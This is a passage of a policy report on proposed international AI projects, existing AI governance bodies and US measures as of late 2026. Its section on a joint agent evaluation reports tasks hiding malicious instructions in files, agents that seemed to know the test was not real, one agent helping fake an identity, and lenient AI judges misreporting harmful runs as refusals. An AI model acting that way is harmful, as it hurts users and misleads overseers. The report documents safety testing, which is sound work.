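The cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard it. Spreading the chips across several countries would make training slower and secrets harder to keep. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

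Members could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could hold and adapt their own copies. After the June suspension, most allies would presumably want copies, because these would keep running if the US cut off access. But each extra copy would give spies another opportunity to steal the model, and somebody would have to inspect the licence holders.

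The US government would make the decisions. Belfield considers giving each government a vote, but expects this would produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies would negotiate terms before joining, and afterwards they could complain or leave.

### Seven tests for a project

Belfield ranks the partnership against a project run by companies and one run by a single government. In the table, 1 is best.

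| Quality | Meaning | Companies | One government | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves and spies can't take the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the model until tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No race that rewards shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of starting a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
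| Not prone to misuse | The developer can't easily use AI to control people or undermine democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

His best argument for including allies is that they would make secrecy harder. A president might secretly order a national project to use advanced AI in a surprise attack, but would struggle to persuade several governments and companies to take part without anyone revealing the plan. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run starts and how much compute it uses, and they could share some of that information with Beijing.

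The ranks are his own judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are. The last row matters more than the others, since a project that never starts can't be safe or legitimate. His rival option is a set of companies under heavy competitive pressure, but companies that had to pass binding government tests might do much better on safety.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a purely American project, in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. They rate the risks of war, of humans losing control of AI, and of a permanent bad regime as high, but the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low, because one government could keep dangerous models away from them. Their pessimism is to be expected, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours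 a halt to advanced AI development.

They give no rating for a version of the project that includes allies. Allies could plausibly reduce the risk of war and of dictatorship, because they would want safeguards against American domination. Their involvement wouldn't make an uncontrollable model easier to control unless the partners used their combined lead to slow down.

### One laboratory for the whole world

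In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a project that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all of the economically useful work people do. Any country could join MAGIC, including China, and the United States and China might champion it together.

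Member governments would make cloud companies block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the draft treaty to halt superintelligence. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, says this cap would let researchers work without a race.

MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them easier to understand and limit. It would build more capable models only after proving the first ones safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be narrow tools for science and medicine, which members would share.

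Security would be strict, with researchers working in separate groups on computers with no internet connection. Their contracts would stop them from taking similar jobs afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a neutral site such as Singapore. They concede that putting everyone in one place could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They don't say how members would vote, and they deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

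### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI. The plan borrows from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began with a dominant American share. The paper says the plan is a work in progress and that many of its details are likely to be wrong.

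The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is too, but the plan leaves it out as a founder to make it easier for China to join later.

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares:

- The United States would hold 52%.
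- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries that follow the rules, including non-members, would receive 10%.
- Later members and investors could buy the remaining 23%.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the model, when to deploy it and what limits to put on the values it learns.

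The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it seems to, because companies can buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could pass the threshold by itself. The only check on major decisions would then be the requirement that the founders agree, which the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out. The draft also doesn't list starting a training run as a major decision, although two thirds would have to approve the safety policy that governs development.

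The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. Washington could already switch off foreigners' AI, as they learned in June, and the kill switches would give the other founders the same power over Washington's. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and nobody could use the model unless six founders agreed.

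| | Belfield's partnership | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the model | Not stated | Not stated | The project |
| Who decides | The United States, after consulting others | No voting rule | Members vote by share, with 52% for the United States |
| Who may use the results | Users and licence holders in member countries | All members, after safety checks | Members, with restricted access for other countries that follow the rules |
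| Training outside the project | Legal, but the best chips go to the project first | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval above 10²⁷ FLOP |

The limit in the last column is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Any member approved for a larger run would have to let overseers check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

### What would governments have to supply?

Money is the most obvious contribution to a joint project, but the amount needed is unknown. Belfield thought in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, about 5 gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, ten million H100s alone would cost about $310 billion.

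Cost estimates vary widely. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Extending the bridge-power blueprint's projections to 2030 at the same rate gives about $37 billion for the leading run and about $75 billion for the leading cluster.

Companies are already spending on this scale. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. A $300 billion project spread over four years would cost $75 billion a year, about a tenth of that. The companies couldn't put all their planned spending into training, because it includes data centres that serve customers. Still, spending this high weakens the argument that frontier AI will soon be too expensive for anyone but governments. Belfield wrote that a company building a cluster for hundreds of billions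 would be "betting the company", but two years later these four together planned to spend more than twice the total cost of his project in a single year.

Sharing the cost is a modest attraction for the United States. Countries that follow the rules would get their 10% share free, so the paying members would have to cover it. If Intelsat for AGI cost $1 trillion, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders about $21 billion each on average, and later investors $256 billion. But for the smaller founders, $21 billion for a vote on frontier AI looks cheap compared with building their own.

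Governments can also provide things that companies can't buy. They can commission power stations, speed up permits and find land. They can promise to buy chips years ahead, which would give Nvidia and TSMC a reason to expand their factories.

Governments can also protect a project against foreign spies. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs, and only the top levels are meant to stop hostile states. At those levels, officials would ask researchers about their money, relatives and drug use, and researchers might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones. He expects this to slow research and put off recruits. American agencies might also reject many of the foreign researchers that an allied project is supposed to attract.

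Finally, the government could contribute legal force. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate scarce supplies and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. The government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere, without nationalising any company, by taking most of the advanced chips for its own project. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

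### Would one project end the race?

Until other developers join, Belfield's partnership would only add a competitor with a very large budget to the race. Once they joined, the race inside the United States would stop. If the four top-tier American companies merged into the project, it would face two rivals, both Chinese, instead of the five that each company faces now. In a stag hunt, where each developer wants to slow down if the others do, the project would then need about 71% confidence, instead of 87%, that each rival would slow down.

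China would still have reasons to continue. A project that excludes it, takes the best chips and aims to give the United States and its allies a clear lead would look to Beijing like a bigger opponent. MAGIC avoids this by including China, but only if China accepts the ban.

Pooling chips could lengthen the US lead. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year, a rival would need about a year of progress to match a run three times larger than its own, and about two years to match one ten times larger. Finke cites an estimate that the US now leads China by about seven months.

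But the project would get that lead by going faster, so dangerous models would arrive sooner. Forethought accepts this and would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over when to stop and start. The trade makes sense only if the members actually stop. Under the voting rules, the United States might be able to keep going alone, and its government would have just spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead. Someone who signed the employees' letter to buy time for safety research could reasonably oppose the project.

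### Checks inside the project

A single developer can be more careful because no competitor will release a model first, but fewer people will be looking for its mistakes. Today a company can find a flaw in a rival's model, or try a different approach to safety when the rival's fails. If everyone used the same model, they would share its flaws, and one theft or bad decision could affect all of them.

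Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how to make a US government project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the project should exist, but proposes seven features for it:

- Technical staff report to leadership at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list.
- The project decides in advance which risks would stop development. Either leaders or technical staff can start an emergency pause.
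- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects new training runs.
- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics office follows rival projects and plans for crises, such as the theft of a model or a power grab from inside.
- Another team works on ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
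- The board limits how far AI systems can speed up the project's own research.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying the system American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who think a decision is unsafe could have someone else argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint.

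The board matters most because it can stop the work, while the other features mainly help people learn about dangers. An allied project could reserve some board seats for foreign governments, giving them more than the right to be consulted. But the board's independence would depend on who appoints and dismisses its members, since a president in a hurry could choose experts who rarely object.

### Who would control the controllers?

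Belfield admits that his proposed partnership would concentrate power, perhaps reducing four frontier projects to one. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating it. But four companies can still compete for customers and staff, and a government can regulate them from outside, whereas a government that owned the project would be regulating itself.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government, because whoever controls such a system could become more powerful than everyone else. It concludes that a coalition of democracies should run the project under temporary rules, with fixed voting shares. The members of Intelsat for AGI would therefore have to agree on permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever comes first.

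Allies would have to share power with the US for five years, even after it no longer needed them. They have the most influence before the project starts, when the US wants their chips, money and researchers. Once the chips are installed, allies that left would lose their access but wouldn't stop the cluster. This is a serious weakness in Belfield's plan, which relies on the threat of leaving. The kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's plan are better in theory, because they would still work after the model exists. But engineers would have to secure them against a government whose soldiers can enter half of the data centres.

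Including allies would also give the project only limited legitimacy. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, around 9% of the world's population, compared with 4% for the United States alone. Forethought calls this group unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but doubts that a larger one is feasible. People elsewhere would get some of the profits and restricted access to the models if their countries followed the rules. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty, but those countries would have no way to enforce the promise.

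### Would rivals attack it?

A country that expects to lose the race might try to stop the leader. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which governments develop AI slowly because each threatens to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could mean corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre.

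The threat can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and interrupt it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would need to be good enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for governments to spy on each other. A joint project would aim for the best security available. If it succeeded, Beijing would no longer be able to see American progress and might attack while it still could.

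One enormous cluster is also easy for an attacker to find. Spreading data centres across nine countries, as Intelsat for AGI would, makes it harder to destroy the project in a single attack, and bombing a site in Japan or Germany would bring another government into the conflict. However, having more data centres also gives spies more sites they could try to infiltrate.

Belfield hopes that agreements to share test results and allow inspections would calm rivals, but he puts these agreements in the last of his five steps, when the project would already be far ahead. Moving them to the first step would be safer. China might then accept a pilot that it could watch, even if it couldn't join.

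### Would the companies agree?

Belfield rejects nationalisation because buying the companies would cost trillions and seizing them would bring years of lawsuits. He wants the companies to be paid partners who profit from the results. This would suit the company that wins the main contract. The others would have to give up their own frontier models or work with older chips. Their executives also hold much of their wealth in shares whose value depends on AI.

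The US government would start a joint AI project with less control over the technology than it had when Intelsat was founded. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that the government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the American rockets. Private companies own almost all of today's AI chips. But the US depends more on its allies now than it did then, which could give the allies better terms.

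OpenAI's leaders raised the possibility of a government-led project in 2023. None of the six industry proposals made between May and September 2026 includes one, though several call for extensive government action of other kinds. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes an alternative that companies might prefer, in which they would keep building AI under government rules while investors around the world bought shares in them. Foreigners would get part of the profits without any laboratories having to merge, but people too poor to buy shares would get nothing from this arrangement. One reader also objected that founders and early investors would gain even more influence over the future.

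## Which international AI bodies already exist, and could they do the job?

Governments have been setting up AI bodies since 2023, and common testing could build on them, but a treaty to limit frontier AI or a joint project to build it would have to start almost from nothing. None of these bodies can inspect a developer against its will or hold back a model. The network of national AI institutes comes closest to doing the technical work that pacing needs, because its members have already tested models together.

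| Body | US position | Binds anyone? | Can inspect? | Covers development or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Member, and its first chair | No | No | Methods for testing models |
| G7 Hiroshima Process and OECD reporting | Member | No | No | Both |
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Signed at Bletchley, refused at Paris | No | No | Both, in general terms |
| International AI Safety Report | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | No | No | Evidence on both |
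| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Opposes them | No | No | Evidence and discussion on both, civilian AI only |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 | Countries that ratify it | No | Mainly use |
| Paris Call | No role reported | No | No | Both |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Its members, but no rules for developers announced | No such power announced | Cooperation in general |
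| Pax Silica | Leads | No | No | Supply chains |
| American AI Exports Program | Runs it | Only through contracts and export licences | No | Sale and use of American AI |

### Promises, reports and one treaty

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, after talks called the Hiroshima Process. The code asks developers to test models for risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow it. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD could easily add a question about how much of a company's AI research its own models do. But it doesn't audit the answers, so a company could hide its progress.

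The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the 16, dropped its own pledge to pause, and the summits had no way to penalise it. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. The next summit was held a year later in New Delhi, and *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (Lokmat Times, 2026) calls it the first global AI summit in the Global South.

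The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. The report doesn't recommend policies, but it gives readers a shared account of the risks, which a pacing agreement would need. Because it is yearly, it can't keep them up to date on how companies' newest internal models behave.

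The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wrote the only treaty on the list that imposes legal duties on how its members handle AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed under President Biden. Countries that ratify the treaty must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and must address the risks from private companies. The treaty excludes national security and most research on systems not yet available for use. Those exceptions include much of what a pacing agreement would have to cover, such as a company using an unreleased model to help build its next one.

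The newest set of promises is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. President Macron gathered about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers in Paris and online. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) lists his three priorities as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to shut their models down. Evaluations would cover loss of control, and a public directory would hold the non-sensitive results.

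Seven companies signed Macron's Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power. Libnanews names the British, Japanese and Finnish leaders among those who took part or responded, but no American official.

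### The vote on the UN panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel has 40 members, who will each year summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Assembly votes to appoint experts are usually a formality, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members.

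The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted for the panel, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

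The panel can't regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what it might lead to. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and agreed on a climate treaty four years later. Some governments also had narrower doubts about the AI panel's independence. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia nominated, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

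The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It brings governments, companies, academics and civil society together to discuss cooperation, but it can't make binding decisions. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI and was named co-lead of the Dialogue's session on safe AI, said the field has plenty of principles but lacks proof that people put them into practice.

The vote matters more for a US-led arrangement than anything the panel is likely to publish. The US government objected even to the UN appointing people to summarise research, so it would probably reject a UN agency that inspected American laboratories. The vote also shows that few governments share its objection. Allies that voted for the panel might follow the United States on AI, but they evidently don't regard American leadership as a substitute for the UN.

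### Two clubs

On 16 July 2026, in the same month as the Geneva meeting, China hosted the signing of a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists 29 founding members and says the organisation will promote cooperation and help AI develop in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founders include Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

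WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the ceremony (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). It might help poorer members get AI systems and training. But China is the only member with a top-tier developer, so any limit it adopted on frontier AI would not cover the four top-tier American developers.

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that works on supply chains for chips and AI. It began in December 2025 with a declaration by the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, and The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced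 new initiatives* (2026) put the membership at 24 countries that day. Its Pax Pass project is for members shipping valuable AI goods through Panama.

Pax Silica includes several of the countries that a US-led agreement would need, such as Japan and South Korea. But its members joined to secure supplies, and the United States has used the group to argue against tight rules. In June the State Department published a separate AI declaration whose nearly three dozen signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government could probably sign that declaration and still accept a common safety test, but a limit on the pace of AI research would be much harder to reconcile with it.

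The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is a sales programme. The Commerce Department chooses packages of American chips, data systems, models and applications from groups of companies, and federal agencies can help finance their sale abroad. This provides half of the bargain Altman proposed in his article, because it offers other countries American technology on terms set by the US government. It lacks the other half, a safety standard that buyers and sellers have to meet. The government could add one to the contracts without a new treaty, although a stricter standard would make the packages harder to sell.

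### What the institutes have tested together

The network of AI institutes is more useful for pacing, because its staff measure what models do. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair.

In late 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the network now concentrates on how to measure AI well. China isn't a member.

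The institutes have published three joint tests. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on standard questions in subjects such as mathematics. They used two testing platforms and recorded their settings to see how these affected the results, as Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains. A test led by Singapore, Japan and Britain followed in February 2025. It examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

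The most ambitious joint test, in July 2025, was about AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the fraud and leaks part, which worked like this:

1. The institutes adapted tasks from public tests, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent but hid a malicious instruction in a file, or were easy to carry out carelessly.
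2. They translated the tasks from English into eight languages, which gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages.
3. Singapore ran two agents on every task, using simulated tools so that nobody could come to harm.
4. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. People fluent in the language then judged the same runs.

The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. In the earlier language test, which used conversations, some pass rates reached about 99%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the lower agent scores are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

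The weaker agent failed 77% of its tasks, but not necessarily all by doing something harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or using a tool wrongly. With 156 tasks and one run of each, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, even if the tasks are a fair sample. The agents sometimes seemed to know that the situation wasn't real. One helped create a fake identity for an American social security application and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly.

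The findings about the judges matter more for a future standard, because a test that relied on a lenient AI judge could clear a dangerous model. The better judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the worse one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. One labeled a run an "outright refusal" after noting that the agent had started the harmful task.

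The United States didn't take part in the agent test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises and finds none after them. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests of their own, but there is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, and Singapore ran the tasks that Kenya had written.

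Adan and colleagues argue that an institute can contribute to a test without being independent, because it may be unable to repeat the test or choose the next one. They can't tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted larger roles. But a lack of independence would be a serious problem for a limit on frontier AI, since a government asked to slow its companies down would want to check the measurements itself.

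### What a common RSI standard would need

A common standard for recursive self-improvement (RSI) would have every developer measure AI's contribution to AI research in the same way and set levels at which somebody has to act. The network laid some of the groundwork when it completed its first guide to good practice at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers choosing a test's purpose, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

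Members also agree that other testers should be able to repeat an evaluation. But the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists two disagreements that would matter a lot here: whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, and how much to publish about dangerous abilities.

The institutes would first need a mandate from their governments to set levels in addition to studying methods. Some measurements would be fairly simple. Anthropic's test of how much a model speeds up a small training run requires only timing the run and checking that the result still works, so institutes could repeat it without an AI judge. Whether a model chooses good research directions is harder to measure, and after the agent test the institutes would be unwise to let another model judge it. The network wouldn't need the power to stop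 anyone, because it could report that a model had passed a level and each country could set the consequences by law, such as a longer wait before the model helps to build its successor.

Getting access would be harder. RSI happens inside companies before they release anything, so testers would need the newest internal models and records of how researchers use them. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the network's strongest member, can't compel a company to provide either. It relies on the companies' goodwill, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In September there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give it their new models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month.

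The institute did test two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and published results on 1 December. So it still gets some access through companies' goodwill, but a company nearing a limit would have a strong reason to withdraw that access.

Only the United States can fix this for most frontier developers, because its law covers four of the six in the top tier. Congress could require those four to admit testers from approved foreign institutes. It would also have to protect the testers from orders like the June suspension, which didn't exempt allies. Companies could fairly object that if ten institutes had access to an unreleased model, spies could target any of them. As a compromise, two institutes could run the same test separately and share their logs with the others, with a different second institute each time.

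The institutes would also need much more money, because a test can quickly become useless. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the British institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called "Zero Energy". GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test. If a new frontier model arrived every two months and each needed a new test of that kind, the institute would always need two or three in preparation.

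If all ten members matched Britain's budget of roughly $80 million, together they would spend about $800 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026, so governments could afford it.

The American institute, CAISSI, would need more than money to be a reliable partner. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research and that a White House office recently asked its officials to report to that office informally. Supporters think this reporting arrangement could bring the institute more influence and funding. But other governments can't check unpublished results, and they may suspect that politics affected any results they do see.

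### Building on the network or starting again

The network's main advantage is that it already exists, with experienced staff and the United States as a member. Its members could agree on an RSI test without asking any parliament to ratify a treaty. But the network took 20 months from its founding to produce its first guide, and in 11 of those months the average speedup on Anthropic's training test grew about seventeenfold. A standard that took as long might describe models no longer in use.

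China's absence is a more basic problem, since the network can't tell either side of a US-China agreement what Alibaba or DeepSeek is doing. Members could invite Chinese testers to work on RSI alone, but would probably refuse to share unreleased American models with them. It would be easier to publish their test method and let Chinese testers apply it to Chinese models. Both governments would then at least be using the same measure and could discuss the results in their own talks. But neither would have much reason to trust the other's figures until outsiders could repeat the tests.

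A new body could include China from the start and give inspectors legal powers. Only a body like that could verify a binding limit on both the US and China. Both governments would have to consent, but the US voted against a panel of researchers, and China has just founded its own organisation, WAICO. WAICO's quick start is poor evidence that a new body could be set up quickly, because WAICO's founders signed before settling how it would work and did not include the US, which has most of the frontier developers.

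Governments therefore have good reason to develop the tests in the network now and leave the powers to a later agreement. Negotiators would then already have a common measure and could focus on where to set the limit. But governments might treat the testing as a substitute for the agreement, as companies might prefer. Without powers, the network could end up recording the automation of AI research while nobody slowed it down.

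The United States could make the difference without chairing the network. Britain and Singapore have led most of the recent work, and the American contribution that nobody else can replace is access to American companies. Other countries can start without that access. On 13 October, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that the British and Canadian institutes would share information on frontier risks, work together on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations. The two institutes could begin by separately running the same RSI test on a model that anyone can download and publishing where their results differ.

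## Has the US government taken up the role?

As of early December 2026, the US government has taken up only a small part of the role. It has arranged to examine models before release, collected safety promises from six companies and agreed to talks with China about AI incidents. It hasn't proposed a limit on the speed of frontier development or an international body to oversee such a limit, and in November President Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposes global regulation of AI.

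The administration's measures range from orders that companies must obey to a speech that obliges nobody to do anything:

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Form | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 to 30 June | Letter under export law | Anthropic |
| Review of frontier models before release | June | Executive order | Federal agencies, but not developers |
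| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Signed promise | Nobody |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | 29 September | Executive order | Federal agencies |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China | September | Diplomatic announcement | Nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Presidential task force | Nobody outside government |
| Limits on remote access to chips | 16 November, in effect from the 19th | Regulation | Chip sellers and data centres |
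| Opposition to global regulation | 19 November | Speech | Nobody |

The two measures that bind companies both decide who may use American technology. Neither tells an American developer how fast it may go.

The June order looks like a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Developers can decline the review, but doing so is risky because the Commerce Department warned in July that it could restrict their models.

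### A one-page promise

The Accord that Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September fits on one page. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That covers all four American developers in the top tier, though not Microsoft or Amazon. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems they weren't meant to reach.
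2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls and monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

A company that kept these promises would be less likely to repeat the Hugging Face break-in. But the four layers report only to people higher up in the company, not to rivals or the government. In a stag hunt, such private reporting builds little trust unless the auditors' findings become public. The promises also don't cover the speed of development, so a company could pass every audit while still racing its rivals.

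No law requires the signatories to comply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", and he describes the general approach as "self-policing". On legislation, the signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. President Biden got similar voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023, when the models were much weaker.

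The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might bring a case against a signatory that advertised its compliance while skipping the audits. The signatory could probably avoid this by openly dropping the promise, as Anthropic did in February with its pledge to pause.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating on the pace of development, and Trump's signature doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. The government has encouraged competitors to meet but hasn't settled what they may agree on.

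One of the orders Trump signed that day does bind federal agencies, but it concerns terminology. It requires them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law allows. In a recent poll, 53% preferred the old term and 9% the new one. The order also directed officials to draft a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress within 60 days, by 28 November. That definition could matter more than the name change, because OpenAI's 2023 post and the halt treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted both use "superintelligence" much more narrowly than the order does. If US law applies the term to ordinary AI such as office chatbots, negotiators will need another term for the systems they want to limit.

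### A task force with 120 days

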